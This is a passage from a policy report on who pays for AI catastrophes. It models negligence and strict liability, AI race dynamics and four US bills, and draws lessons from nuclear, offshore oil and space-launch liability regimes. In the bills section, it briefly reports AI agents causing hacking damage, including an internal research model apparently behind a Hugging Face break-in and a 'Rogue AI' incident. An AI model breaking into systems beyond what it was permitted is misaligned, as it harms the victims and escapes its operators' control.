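A negligence rule can lead an operator to take full care even when it bears much less than the full harm. In the yearly spending model, an operator meets the $78 million standard once its share of the harm passes about 37%, while under strict liability it takes the same care only if it bears all of the harm.

The 37% comes from comparing two costs. An operator that complies spends m × ln(p₀ × D / m), where p₀ is the yearly risk with no care and m measures how much it costs to reduce that risk. An operator that chooses to be negligent spends m × ln(p₀ × s × D / m) on care and expects to pay m in damages. Compliance is cheaper when

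ln(1/s) < 1,

or when s is above 1/e, about 0.37. The size of the catastrophe and the starting risk have dropped out. The result does depend on the model's assumption that each extra dollar reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion.

Courts may set the wrong standard, and the share needed for compliance changes quickly when they do.

| Yearly care the court requires | Share above which the operator complies | Expected harm per year if it complies |
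|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 5% | $135 million |
| $60 million | 15% | $50 million |
| $78 million | 37% | $20 million |
| $98 million | 100% | $7 million |

A stricter standard can therefore produce less care. An operator that can pay only a tenth of the harm spends $32 million on precautions when the court demands $78 million. If the court demands only $52 million, the operator will comply, though only just, and expected harm falls from $200 million a year to $74 million. Judges would find it hard to lower the standard deliberately, because they must judge an operator by what a reasonable company would have done, with no allowance for being too poor to pay for its accidents.

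The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. In the model, a careless operator pays for every accident, including those that proper care wouldn't have prevented. If courts charged it only for the additional accidents its carelessness caused, it would save less by complying, and the share needed for full care would go back up to 100%. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from judges relaxing the rules of causation for plainly careless defendants, which Ramakrishnan found they often do.

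A court that applies negligence needs to know how much each precaution reduces the risk, how large a disaster the operator should have assumed, and what the operator did. It will notice a missing security audit more easily than a shallow one, so operators may spend too much on tests that produce good paperwork and too little on research whose value is hard to show. Under strict liability the court does not need this information, but it must still decide whether the model caused the harm.

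The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, prefers strict liability. One reason, argued in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies control the evidence. The objection is serious, but disclosure orders and presumptions like those in the new European rules could meet much of it while keeping the negligence standard.

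The institute also argues that frontier AI remains very risky even with safeguards. A negligence rule handles this poorly because a careful operator ignores the remaining risk. Suppose a system earns $90 million a year before safety costs. Proper care costs $78 million and still leaves $20 million in expected harm, so the public would be better off without the system. Under negligence, the operator spends the $78 million, owes nothing for accidents and keeps a $12 million profit. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $8 million and would not run the system. Shavell made the general point in 1980 that strict liability affects how much of a dangerous activity companies undertake as well as how carefully they do it.

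Negligence is therefore the better rule for an operator that could pay for only 40% of the harm, as long as the court knows what good care looks like. Strict liability is better for an operator that can pay in full, especially if no court could judge the research that safety requires, or if the main danger is that the operator runs too many systems.

### Racing against a rival

The threshold is calculated as if the operator decided alone. In Tan's model of a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, the loss that both players share does not affect a player's decision, but damages do.

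Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that the system is safe, and P the penalty for causing a disaster. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys once V exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × P) / π.

If deployment costs $10 billion and is 90% likely to be safe, a player that faces no penalty deploys once winning is worth $11 billion. If a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until winning was worth $233 billion.

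To make a player wait as long as the planner would, P has to be $2 trillion. Tan calls this the "double liability rule" because it is twice what each player would lose, but it is full liability for the combined harm. The figure assumes that nobody except the two players suffers. This is reasonable for Tan's players, which are states representing their whole populations, but companies in such a race would have to pay for everyone else's losses too.

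Tan accepts that nobody could post $2 trillion, but smaller penalties still help. A penalty of $100 billion, 5% of the combined loss, doubles the value at which a player deploys, from $11 billion to $22 billion. Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize has the same effect, and doing both raises the figure to $44 billion. Sharing the prize would match the planner's threshold on its own only if the loser received almost 48% of it.

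Tan describes the penalty as collateral that a player forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In the formula, however, the player pays the penalty only if there is a disaster. If the player were certain to lose its collateral, $200 billion would be enough to deter it in this example, instead of $2 trillion.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and the rival's 80%, deploying first appears to save it $100 billion of expected loss. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. A $1 trillion penalty would only cancel out the premium. Liability might still help, since a company that expects to pay for its own failures has a reason to check whether its confidence is justified.

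Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more hopeful that firms will stop developing a dangerous technology. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and each step forward by the leader risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so firms that stop can keep earning from what they have already built. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too.

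If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they never go past the point where

proportional gain in profit from one more step = chance of disaster from that step.

A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. Even so, competition can keep both firms going much longer than they otherwise would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's market share depends partly on being ahead. With values taken from their charts, the firms may continue for up to 3.5 units of time, compared with 1.0 if being ahead did not affect market share.

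The basic model does not include damages. If the firm that caused the disaster also had to pay a penalty equal to the value of all its future profits, its expected loss from each step would double, and the limit would fall from 3.5 to 1.7. The firm would have to pay from insurance or money set aside, because the disaster would have wiped out its future profits.

This cooperation can break down if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm may then lose so much by stopping first that both go on until disaster is certain. Mistrust can have a similar effect. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic that would never stop, racing to disaster is the only outcome. At moderate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Faster monitoring can even make things worse at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other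 has stopped.

The two models differ mainly over what a rival does when a company halts. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, so halting removes almost none of the shared risk, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it can lead the rival to stop too, which makes it far more effective. Fudenberg and Koh begin with evidence that some companies share their view of the problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements aren't binding, and a company that intended to keep going might say the same.

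If Amodei is right, liability is useful but limited. It gives each company its own reason to stop earlier, which matters most when companies don't trust each other. But it doesn't help a company find out what its rivals are doing, and a rival in a country that doesn't enforce liability judgments could continue.

### Four bills in the United States

American legislators and campaigners have proposed very different rules for how much developers should pay. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for any state to adopt. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from some claims. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue over AI products. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and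 Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, deals with hacking by AI agents.

| Bill | Rule for developers | Size of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Strict liability | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability if they published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from certain weapons or an autonomous crime |
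| AI LEAD Act | Liability for careless design or warnings, broken promises and defects | Any |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking ability they knew or should have known about | Any hacking damage |

The Transportation Department values a life at $14.2 million, so 100 deaths amount to a loss of about $1.4 billion. The death and property limits in the first two bills are therefore roughly consistent with each other, and both are far below the $100 billion in this report's main example.

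The Future of Life Institute's bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. It would cover developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, though the figure is in brackets for legislators to change. A developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the whole award from any one of them, and that developer could seek contributions from the others. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

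For a $1 billion disaster, this could make liability close to full. In the earlier example, an operator with a 50% chance of losing in court, and liable for 60% of the harm if it lost, had a threshold of 21%. That would fall to 6.25% if the operator were certain to pay for all the harm. For a $100 billion disaster, the threshold for an operator with $10 billion would fall only from 1.25% to 0.625%. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, leaves smaller accidents to existing law, and doesn't define which financial losses victims could recover.

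Cloud providers are exempt unless they help shape the model or belong to the same corporate group as its developer, although other laws could still make them liable. The institute reasons that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the models. The bill would also stop developers from making such businesses cover the developers' damages. This reasoning makes sense for a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, but less sense for a large cloud provider that ignores a stolen model running on its chips.

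SB 3444 uses almost the same definition of a disaster for the opposite purpose. If a careless developer's model helped someone build a chemical weapon that killed 99 people and seriously injured no one else, the developer could be liable under ordinary law, but the bill could remove that liability if the weapon killed 100. In the earlier example, a developer with no liability and $5 billion of its own at stake halts only when the chance of disaster reaches 1.25%, while the public would want it to halt at 0.0625%. The bill's exception for recklessness would limit this effect, because a developer that ignored a clear alarm might lose its protection.

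To qualify under the bill, a developer must publish a safety protocol and a report on its tests, and must have followed the protocol before releasing the model. It doesn't have to keep following the protocol after release to qualify, though many warnings would arrive then. A developer can skip these requirements for a new model if it doesn't expect the model to differ materially in capability or risk from one it has already evaluated. It can also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

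OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). PPC Land describes this as a shift for the company, which had mostly fought restrictive bills. The bill's terms suggest the arguments for it: developers would publish more about safety, one set of rules could satisfy several governments, and companies wouldn't face ruin over crimes they hadn't knowingly risked. Publication would help outsiders judge a developer's care, but the liability protection would remove the penalty for doing the published tests badly unless the developer was reckless.

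Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would create an incident-reporting system. It defines catastrophic risk as an incident that could kill or seriously injure 50 people. It would make developers liable for serious harm to children, but Fortune's account mentions no similar liability for catastrophes. The Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

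The AI LEAD Act treats AI systems as products. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would cover much of the purely economic loss that negligence law leaves out. Following safety regulations would count in a developer's favour but wouldn't protect it from liability, unlike under SB 3444. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, victims could claim from the business that used its system. That would give business customers a reason to avoid developers that couldn't pay for an accident.

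For most design claims, the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. This is close to proving negligence, even though the act also provides for strict liability for defects. Both rules refer to the product at the time of sale or distribution, so it is unclear how they would apply to a model the developer had used only internally. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

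Supporters of the AI LEAD Act have focused on harm to users. Senator Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to design products with safety in mind, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement also quotes the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would presumably bring many of the cases.

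The AI Agent Accountability Act better fits the break-ins of 2026. Dickinson Wright explains that federal hacking law generally requires intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply that law to businesses that knowingly run an agent which recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop them. The bill would not cover a disaster that involved no hacking, such as one caused by an AI-designed biological virus.

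Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would face prison unless they developed AI responsibly. The threat of prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay for a catastrophe, and it acts directly on the people who decide whether to halt. But it might make managers halt too readily, because they would personally be punished for a catastrophe, while customers would bear most of the losses from an outage. Staff who feared prosecution might also write down fewer warnings.

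The main objection to these federal bills is competition with China. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* contrasts Hawley with Republican colleagues who stress the need to keep up, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation. Hawley replies that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause like any other manufacturer. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable. Tan's model partly supports the China objection, since a penalty that only American companies pay would slow them but not their foreign rivals. The objection is weaker against claims for ordinary break-ins, which cost a large developer little compared with the value of staying ahead.

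When Dickinson Wright published its analysis on 9 November, the AI Agent Accountability Act was still a proposal, and no federal statute covered liability for AI agents. Plaintiffs had begun to test existing law instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and Florida's attorney general had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI defended itself in the California case partly by pointing out that it had slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. If courts accept such evidence, pausing will reduce what a developer expects to pay even without a new statute.

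## What nuclear power, oil and other hazardous industries show

No court has yet decided who pays for an AI catastrophe, so legislators are guessing how companies would respond to proposed liability laws. Nuclear power, offshore oil and spaceflight have had special liability rules for decades, and nuclear power and offshore oil have had disasters large enough to test those rules.

| Regime | What the operator pays | Who pays above that | Largest test |
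|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | $500 million of insurance per site, then up to $166 million per reactor from every reactor owner | Congress decides | Three Mile Island, 1979: $71 million |
| Nuclear power under the Paris Convention | At least €700 million | The home state, then member states jointly, up to €1.5 billion in all | No major accident |
| Japanese nuclear power | Everything | The state, if parliament approves | Fukushima, 2011: ¥23.4 trillion |
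| US offshore oil | All clean-up costs, plus damages up to a cap that has exceptions | A fund financed by a tax on oil | Deepwater Horizon, 2010: about $65 billion |
| US space launches | Insurance for the "maximum probable loss", at most $500 million | The federal government, if Congress votes the money | No government payout |

### Price-Anderson

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could ruin them and insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cap the industry's liability and ensure that money up to the cap would be available to pay claims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) puts the original private cover at $50 million to $65 million, with a federal guarantee above it. Contributions from other reactor owners have since largely replaced that guarantee.

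The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, publishes the current figures. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must buy $500 million of private insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as industry self-insurance. If even that might not be enough, each owner can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. The total is

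$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

Above this amount, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help. Before more than 15% of the money can be paid out, a federal court must approve a plan that sets out which claims come first.

Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner near a damaged reactor would depend on this fund. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses too, but there is no similar fund for the victims.

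The scheme worked well at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million available in the first layer at the time of the accident. The second layer has never been used.

The act does much less to deter the owner that causes an accident. Japan now expects compensation for Fukushima to reach ¥13.8 trillion, or about $92 billion at ¥150 to the dollar. If an American reactor did this much damage, its owner would contribute $166 million for that reactor, or 0.18% of the total, and every other owner would contribute the same amount per reactor.

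Suppose shutting the reactor down would cost $50 million and remove 80% of the risk, as in the earlier examples. If the owner cared only about its contribution, it would shut the reactor down once the chance of the accident reached 38%, while the public would want it to do so at 0.07%. If the accident would also cost the owner $5 billion in lost plant and business, it would shut the reactor down at 1.2%. Nearly all of its financial incentive therefore comes from the potential loss of its own plant and business.

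Sharing accident costs gives owners a reason to watch one another. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout also credits peer pressure, dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulation, so shared costs are only part of the explanation.

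The second layer also depends on the owners' ability to pay. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined the insurance rules for reactors owned by limited liability companies. These companies raise the same worry about ability to pay as the project companies behind data centres. At the time, an owner owed at most $95.8 million per reactor and $10 million in any one year, so paying the full contribution would have taken nearly ten years.

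### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the American cap a subsidy, because reactor owners pay nothing for the risk of damage above it. The yearly value of the subsidy to each reactor is

chance of an accident × average damage above the cap.

Economists have disagreed for more than thirty years about the size of the subsidy that nuclear operators receive from the Price-Anderson Act's limit on their liability. Dubin and Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) used the premiums insurers charged for the first layer of coverage to estimate a subsidy of $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the limit in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in a 1998 comment, which reduced the $22 million to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating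 Electricity* (2008) estimated about $600,000. For 95 reactors, the post-1988 estimates range from $57 million to $2.1 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation.

Most of the disagreement is about how likely very rare accidents are. An accident with $92 billion of damage would exceed the liability cap by about $76 billion. The subsidy is therefore $7.6 million a year per reactor if the yearly probability of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor, but $760,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two major disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which suggests the higher probability. The industry can reply that Chernobyl's design had no Western equivalent and that few American reactors face tsunamis.

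These figures also overstate the cap's value to an owner. A utility with $30 billion in assets gains nothing from protection against liability above $30 billion, because bankruptcy already protects it from that.

### The nuclear conventions

Most western European countries with reactors belong to the Paris Convention of 1960. According to Tran, private insurance must cover at least €700 million, the country where the accident happened adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add at least €300 million. These minimums total €1.5 billion, about 2% of the compensation Japan expects to pay for Fukushima. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each country set its own limits.

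Both conventions direct every claim to the reactor's operator, a rule lawyers call channelling. Victims don't have to prove carelessness or work out which supplier made the faulty part, and they sue in the country where the accident happened. The operator is liable even if terrorists caused the damage. Germany and Austria contested channelling when the Paris Convention was drafted. According to Tran, the case against channelling is that an operator may not be able to bear the whole risk and that a negligent supplier escapes liability.

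The treaties have been weakest in covering damage that crosses borders. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a country that belonged to one convention created no automatic liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to foreign farmers whose produce was contaminated. China still belongs to neither. A newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, would add only about $57 million in compensation after an accident in the United States, according to the NRC.

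### Fukushima

Japan is one of the few countries that have chosen unlimited liability for nuclear operators, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). Under a 1961 law, the operator alone must pay for all the damage, even if it was not careless. But it had to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover in advance. If the damage exceeded that, the government had to provide whatever aid the operator needed, subject to parliament's approval, according to OECD (2012) slides.

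In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law excuses operators after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply the exception, so the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damage.

TEPCO could not pay for the damage from the Fukushima accident of March 2011. *Distributing the Costs of Nuclear Core Melts* (Kanamori and Kåberger, 2019) reports that the company's equity had fallen to about ¥1.2 trillion by the end of that month, while its 2012 business plan put compensation alone at ¥2.5 trillion. The paper argues that an ordinary company would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have lost everything. Instead, the government created a public corporation to give TEPCO the money for compensation. The corporation also bought ¥1 trillion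 of new shares, which gave it 54.69% of the company, and the existing shareholders kept their shares.

The official cost estimate rose to ¥10.6 trillion in 2014 and ¥21.5 trillion in 2017, partly because the 2012 figure had left out decontamination and decommissioning. The current estimate is ¥23.4 trillion, according to The Japan News' *Tepco’s Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). The official figure a year after the accident was about a ninth of that.

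日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) reports a finding by Japan's Board of Audit that TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation by March 2026 and had received ¥11.50 trillion from the state to do so. The insurance arranged in advance was also partly public. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) lists ¥188.9 billion received under an indemnity contract with the government.

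The state expects to recover the money over decades. All nuclear operators pay yearly contributions, and TEPCO usually pays extra. Under the 2017 plan, a charge for using the electricity network is also meant to recover ¥2.4 trillion, some of it from customers who buy no nuclear power. The government hopes to make another ¥4 trillion by selling its TEPCO shares at an average of ¥1,500 each, though their average price in the last fiscal year was ¥615. The auditors expect the state to recover its ¥15.4 trillion in fiscal year 2050 if everything goes to plan, or in 2065 if the share price and TEPCO's extra payments stay at recent levels.

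TEPCO's share of the costs is hard to determine. In the auditors' main projection, TEPCO contributes ¥5.1 trillion of the ¥15.4 trillion, or a third. The Japan News reports that TEPCO is expected to bear about ¥17 trillion of the full ¥23.4 trillion, or 73%. The ¥17 trillion includes decommissioning and appears to include the hoped-for gain on the state's shares.

TEPCO's incentive to prevent the accident depended on how much the people who controlled the company could lose. Its shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion on the day of the earthquake, so its owners could have lost at most 15% of the current bill. Suppose a higher sea wall would have cost ¥50 billion and removed 80% of the risk. The public would have wanted the wall if the chance of the disaster over the plant's life was above 0.27%. Shareholders who expected to lose their entire investment would have wanted it only if the chance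 was above 1.8%, and those who expected a rescue would have required an even higher chance.

Kanamori and Kåberger cite a parliamentary investigation that held TEPCO responsible for neglecting warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident. Unlimited liability did not prevent this neglect, but nobody can tell from one accident whether TEPCO would have been even less careful if its liability had been capped.

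Strict liability made it easier for victims to win. In September 2026 a court in Osaka held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence, according to Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*. It awarded about ¥90 million to 103 people, or about ¥870,000 each, more than 15 years after the accident. Claims that depended on fault were less successful. The same court rejected the case against the government. In another case, a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, more than they could ever have paid. A higher court overturned that order in 2025, ruling that they could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026).

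Japan's power companies have since asked for limited liability, with the state responsible for damages above the limit, according to the industry association JAIF. In practice the state already pays for much of what operators can't, so a formal limit would mainly make that clear before an accident.

### Deepwater Horizon

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. Under the act, the company responsible for an offshore well must pay for the whole clean-up of a spill. It must also pay damages, even if it was not careless, up to a cap that was $75 million in 2010 and is now about $168 million. The cap does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, even if a contractor was to blame. A fund financed by a tax on oil can pay further claims, up to a limit that was $1 billion per spill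 in 2010.

Unlike ordinary negligence law, the act also covers purely economic loss. A fisherman or hotel owner can claim profits lost because oil damaged the waters or beaches their business depends on, even if their own property is untouched.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. BP announced that it would not rely on the liability cap and agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault. BP later settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including the clean-up, private claims and penalties.

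BP paid for most of the harm, but only because it could afford to. The law required offshore operators to prove in advance that they could pay for damage, but it never required proof of more than $150 million. A driller worth $5 billion would have gone bankrupt and left most of the bill unpaid.

The threat of paying for a blowout did not make BP careful enough. On the day of the explosion, it sent home a crew that could have tested the cement sealing the well. Representatives Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, who led a congressional inquiry, wrote in June 2010 that the test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours. The rig cost roughly $1 million a day, so the test would have cost BP up to about $630,000 in total. Even if the test removed only a tenth of the risk of a $65 billion loss, it would have been worth the money to BP if the chance of a blowout was at least 1 in 10,000.

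The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill mainly blamed bad management. If the people making decisions on a rig don't weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of preventing it, increasing the company's liability won't change what they decide.

### Space launches

American law requires a launch company to carry insurance based on how much damage a failed launch could do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss, an amount that damage to outsiders has less than a 1-in-10-million chance of exceeding. The company must insure itself for that amount, up to $500 million. If claims exceed the insurance, the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, but only if Congress appropriates the money. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

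No accident has yet required the government to pay. When a SpaceX Starship broke up in January 2025 and dropped debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, the FAA reported minor damage to one vehicle. Claims between countries fall under a 1972 treaty that makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

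The FAA's method works because engineers know where a rocket might fall and roughly how many people live there. Applied to AI accidents, its answer would depend heavily on α, the exponent in the power law described earlier, and nobody knows what α is for these accidents. Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs at least $1 billion, and larger losses follow that power law. By the FAA's standard, the maximum probable loss is $464 billion if α is 1.5 and $10 trillion if α is 1. The $500 million ceiling would cover a tiny part of either loss.

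### Does liability change what companies do?

Disasters are too rare to show whether liability makes companies safer. Better evidence comes from smaller accidents, where researchers can compare thousands of companies before and after a change in the rules.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies how a bond requirement affected oil and gas producers in Texas. Many small producers used to go bankrupt and leave the state to plug their old wells. From about 2002, Texas made every producer post a bond that the state could keep if the producer broke the rules. The bond was typically $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells the producer had. The requirement began to apply to producers at different times, as their yearly registrations came up for renewal, so Boomhower could separate its effect from that of changes in the oil price.

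Roughly one producer in twenty left the market immediately, and those with poor environmental records were more likely to leave. Small producers that stayed cut their output by around 5%, polluted less and abandoned fewer wells, while most large producers carried on as before. This is the pattern to expect if small companies had been counting on bankruptcy to limit their costs. It also suggests that requiring a company to put up even a modest sum beforehand can change its behaviour.

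Liability can also push dangerous work towards companies that can't pay damages. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to substances that cause cancer years later. Between 1967 and 1980, as lawsuits over such diseases became a greater threat, the number of small companies grew faster in the more hazardous industries. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%. Other differences between the industries may explain part of the increase. A large cloud company could avoid liability in a similar way by leaving its riskiest customers to a small provider with heavy debts.

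The strongest evidence on insurance comes from petrol stations. Federal law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks, and many states set up funds that covered owners for a flat fee, whatever the condition of their tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old tanks without leak protection. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. Leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20%, which prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved more than $400 million over eight years.

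That is about $130,000 a leak. A $100 billion catastrophe would be about 750,000 times as large. Fuel tank insurers could base their prices on thousands of past leaks, and they could see what kind of tank an owner had. AI insurers don't have either advantage yet, so they might not be able to tell which developer deserves the lower premium.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Trout thinks AI resembles nuclear power in its early years, when the risks were large and uncertain and there was no record of past losses. Nuclear insurers coped by modelling how accidents might happen and sending engineers to inspect the plants. Trout also argues that a liability cap weakens deterrence only slightly if it is well above what the company could pay. Trout therefore proposes a similar regime for AI developers.

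Kierans and colleagues call nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they study. In both cases the harm could exceed what the industry could pay, so governments have to decide before a disaster who is liable, when and for how much. They also note that a nuclear operator that neglects security is liable for what thieves or saboteurs do, which is a useful precedent for the liability of developers whose models are stolen. They accept that a cap on liability limits the compensation but does not change the danger.

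Kierans and colleagues compare AI with civilian nuclear power stations. This convincingly answers critics who reject comparisons with nuclear weapons because governments control the weapons centrally and their effects are physically limited. Kierans and colleagues also concede that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes seem unclear, but say that better classifications are making AI risks easier to analyse. This argument is less convincing, because a longer list of possible accidents doesn't give an insurer the probability of any of them.

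Trout calls the nuclear regime a successful precedent. It has paid claims quickly, but its worst accident used only half of the first layer of insurance. Fukushima was a harder test, and compensation there depended on the state. American reactors must also satisfy federal inspectors, so liability can't fully explain their safety record.

The physical differences between nuclear reactors and AI models matter a great deal. A reactor stays on its licensed site and instruments can trace radiation back to it, whereas a stolen model can run in several countries at once and be hard to trace. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without outside regulators seeing them. It would be hard to keep a power station out of regulators' sight in this way.

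A reactor accident also destroys the operator's own reactor, and in the example above that loss was nearly all of the operator's incentive to prevent accidents. An AI system can do great damage elsewhere while leaving the developer's chips and buildings intact, so the developer mainly risks its reputation. An AI law that copied Price-Anderson's small contributions would therefore lack nuclear power's main deterrent, the risk of losing the reactor.

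Tran doubts that channelling suits AI. A nuclear operator is usually a large company with one obvious facility, while an AI product may combine one company's model with another's data and a third's software. If the law sent every claim to the last company in the chain, that company might be a start-up with no money. Tran thinks choosing the right party may be close to impossible. That seems too pessimistic for frontier models, which a few large developers train and monitor, but the choice is much harder when a model has been stolen or can be freely downloaded.

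A law for AI would also have to define the event that triggers it. Instruments can measure a release of radiation, but Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Some AI harms might build up over years, as radiation-induced cancers do, with no single accident to date them from.

Public money is also harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power. Governments backed nuclear power for its electricity, and Tran questions whether taxpayers should stand behind private AI companies whose products are less clearly a public good. A government guarantee could let the companies keep the profits while the public covers the losses. Japan's government, which never formally promised unlimited payment, is still waiting to get most of its money back.

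## Making operators answer for losses larger than they can pay

An operator with $10 billion in collectable assets that causes a $100 billion catastrophe will leave $90 billion unpaid, however strict the law. Several proposals try to restore the operator's incentive to prevent losses it can't pay for. Most would make the operator pay before any disaster or charge it for disasters that nearly happened, and one would make its competitors pay the rest.

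### Compulsory insurance

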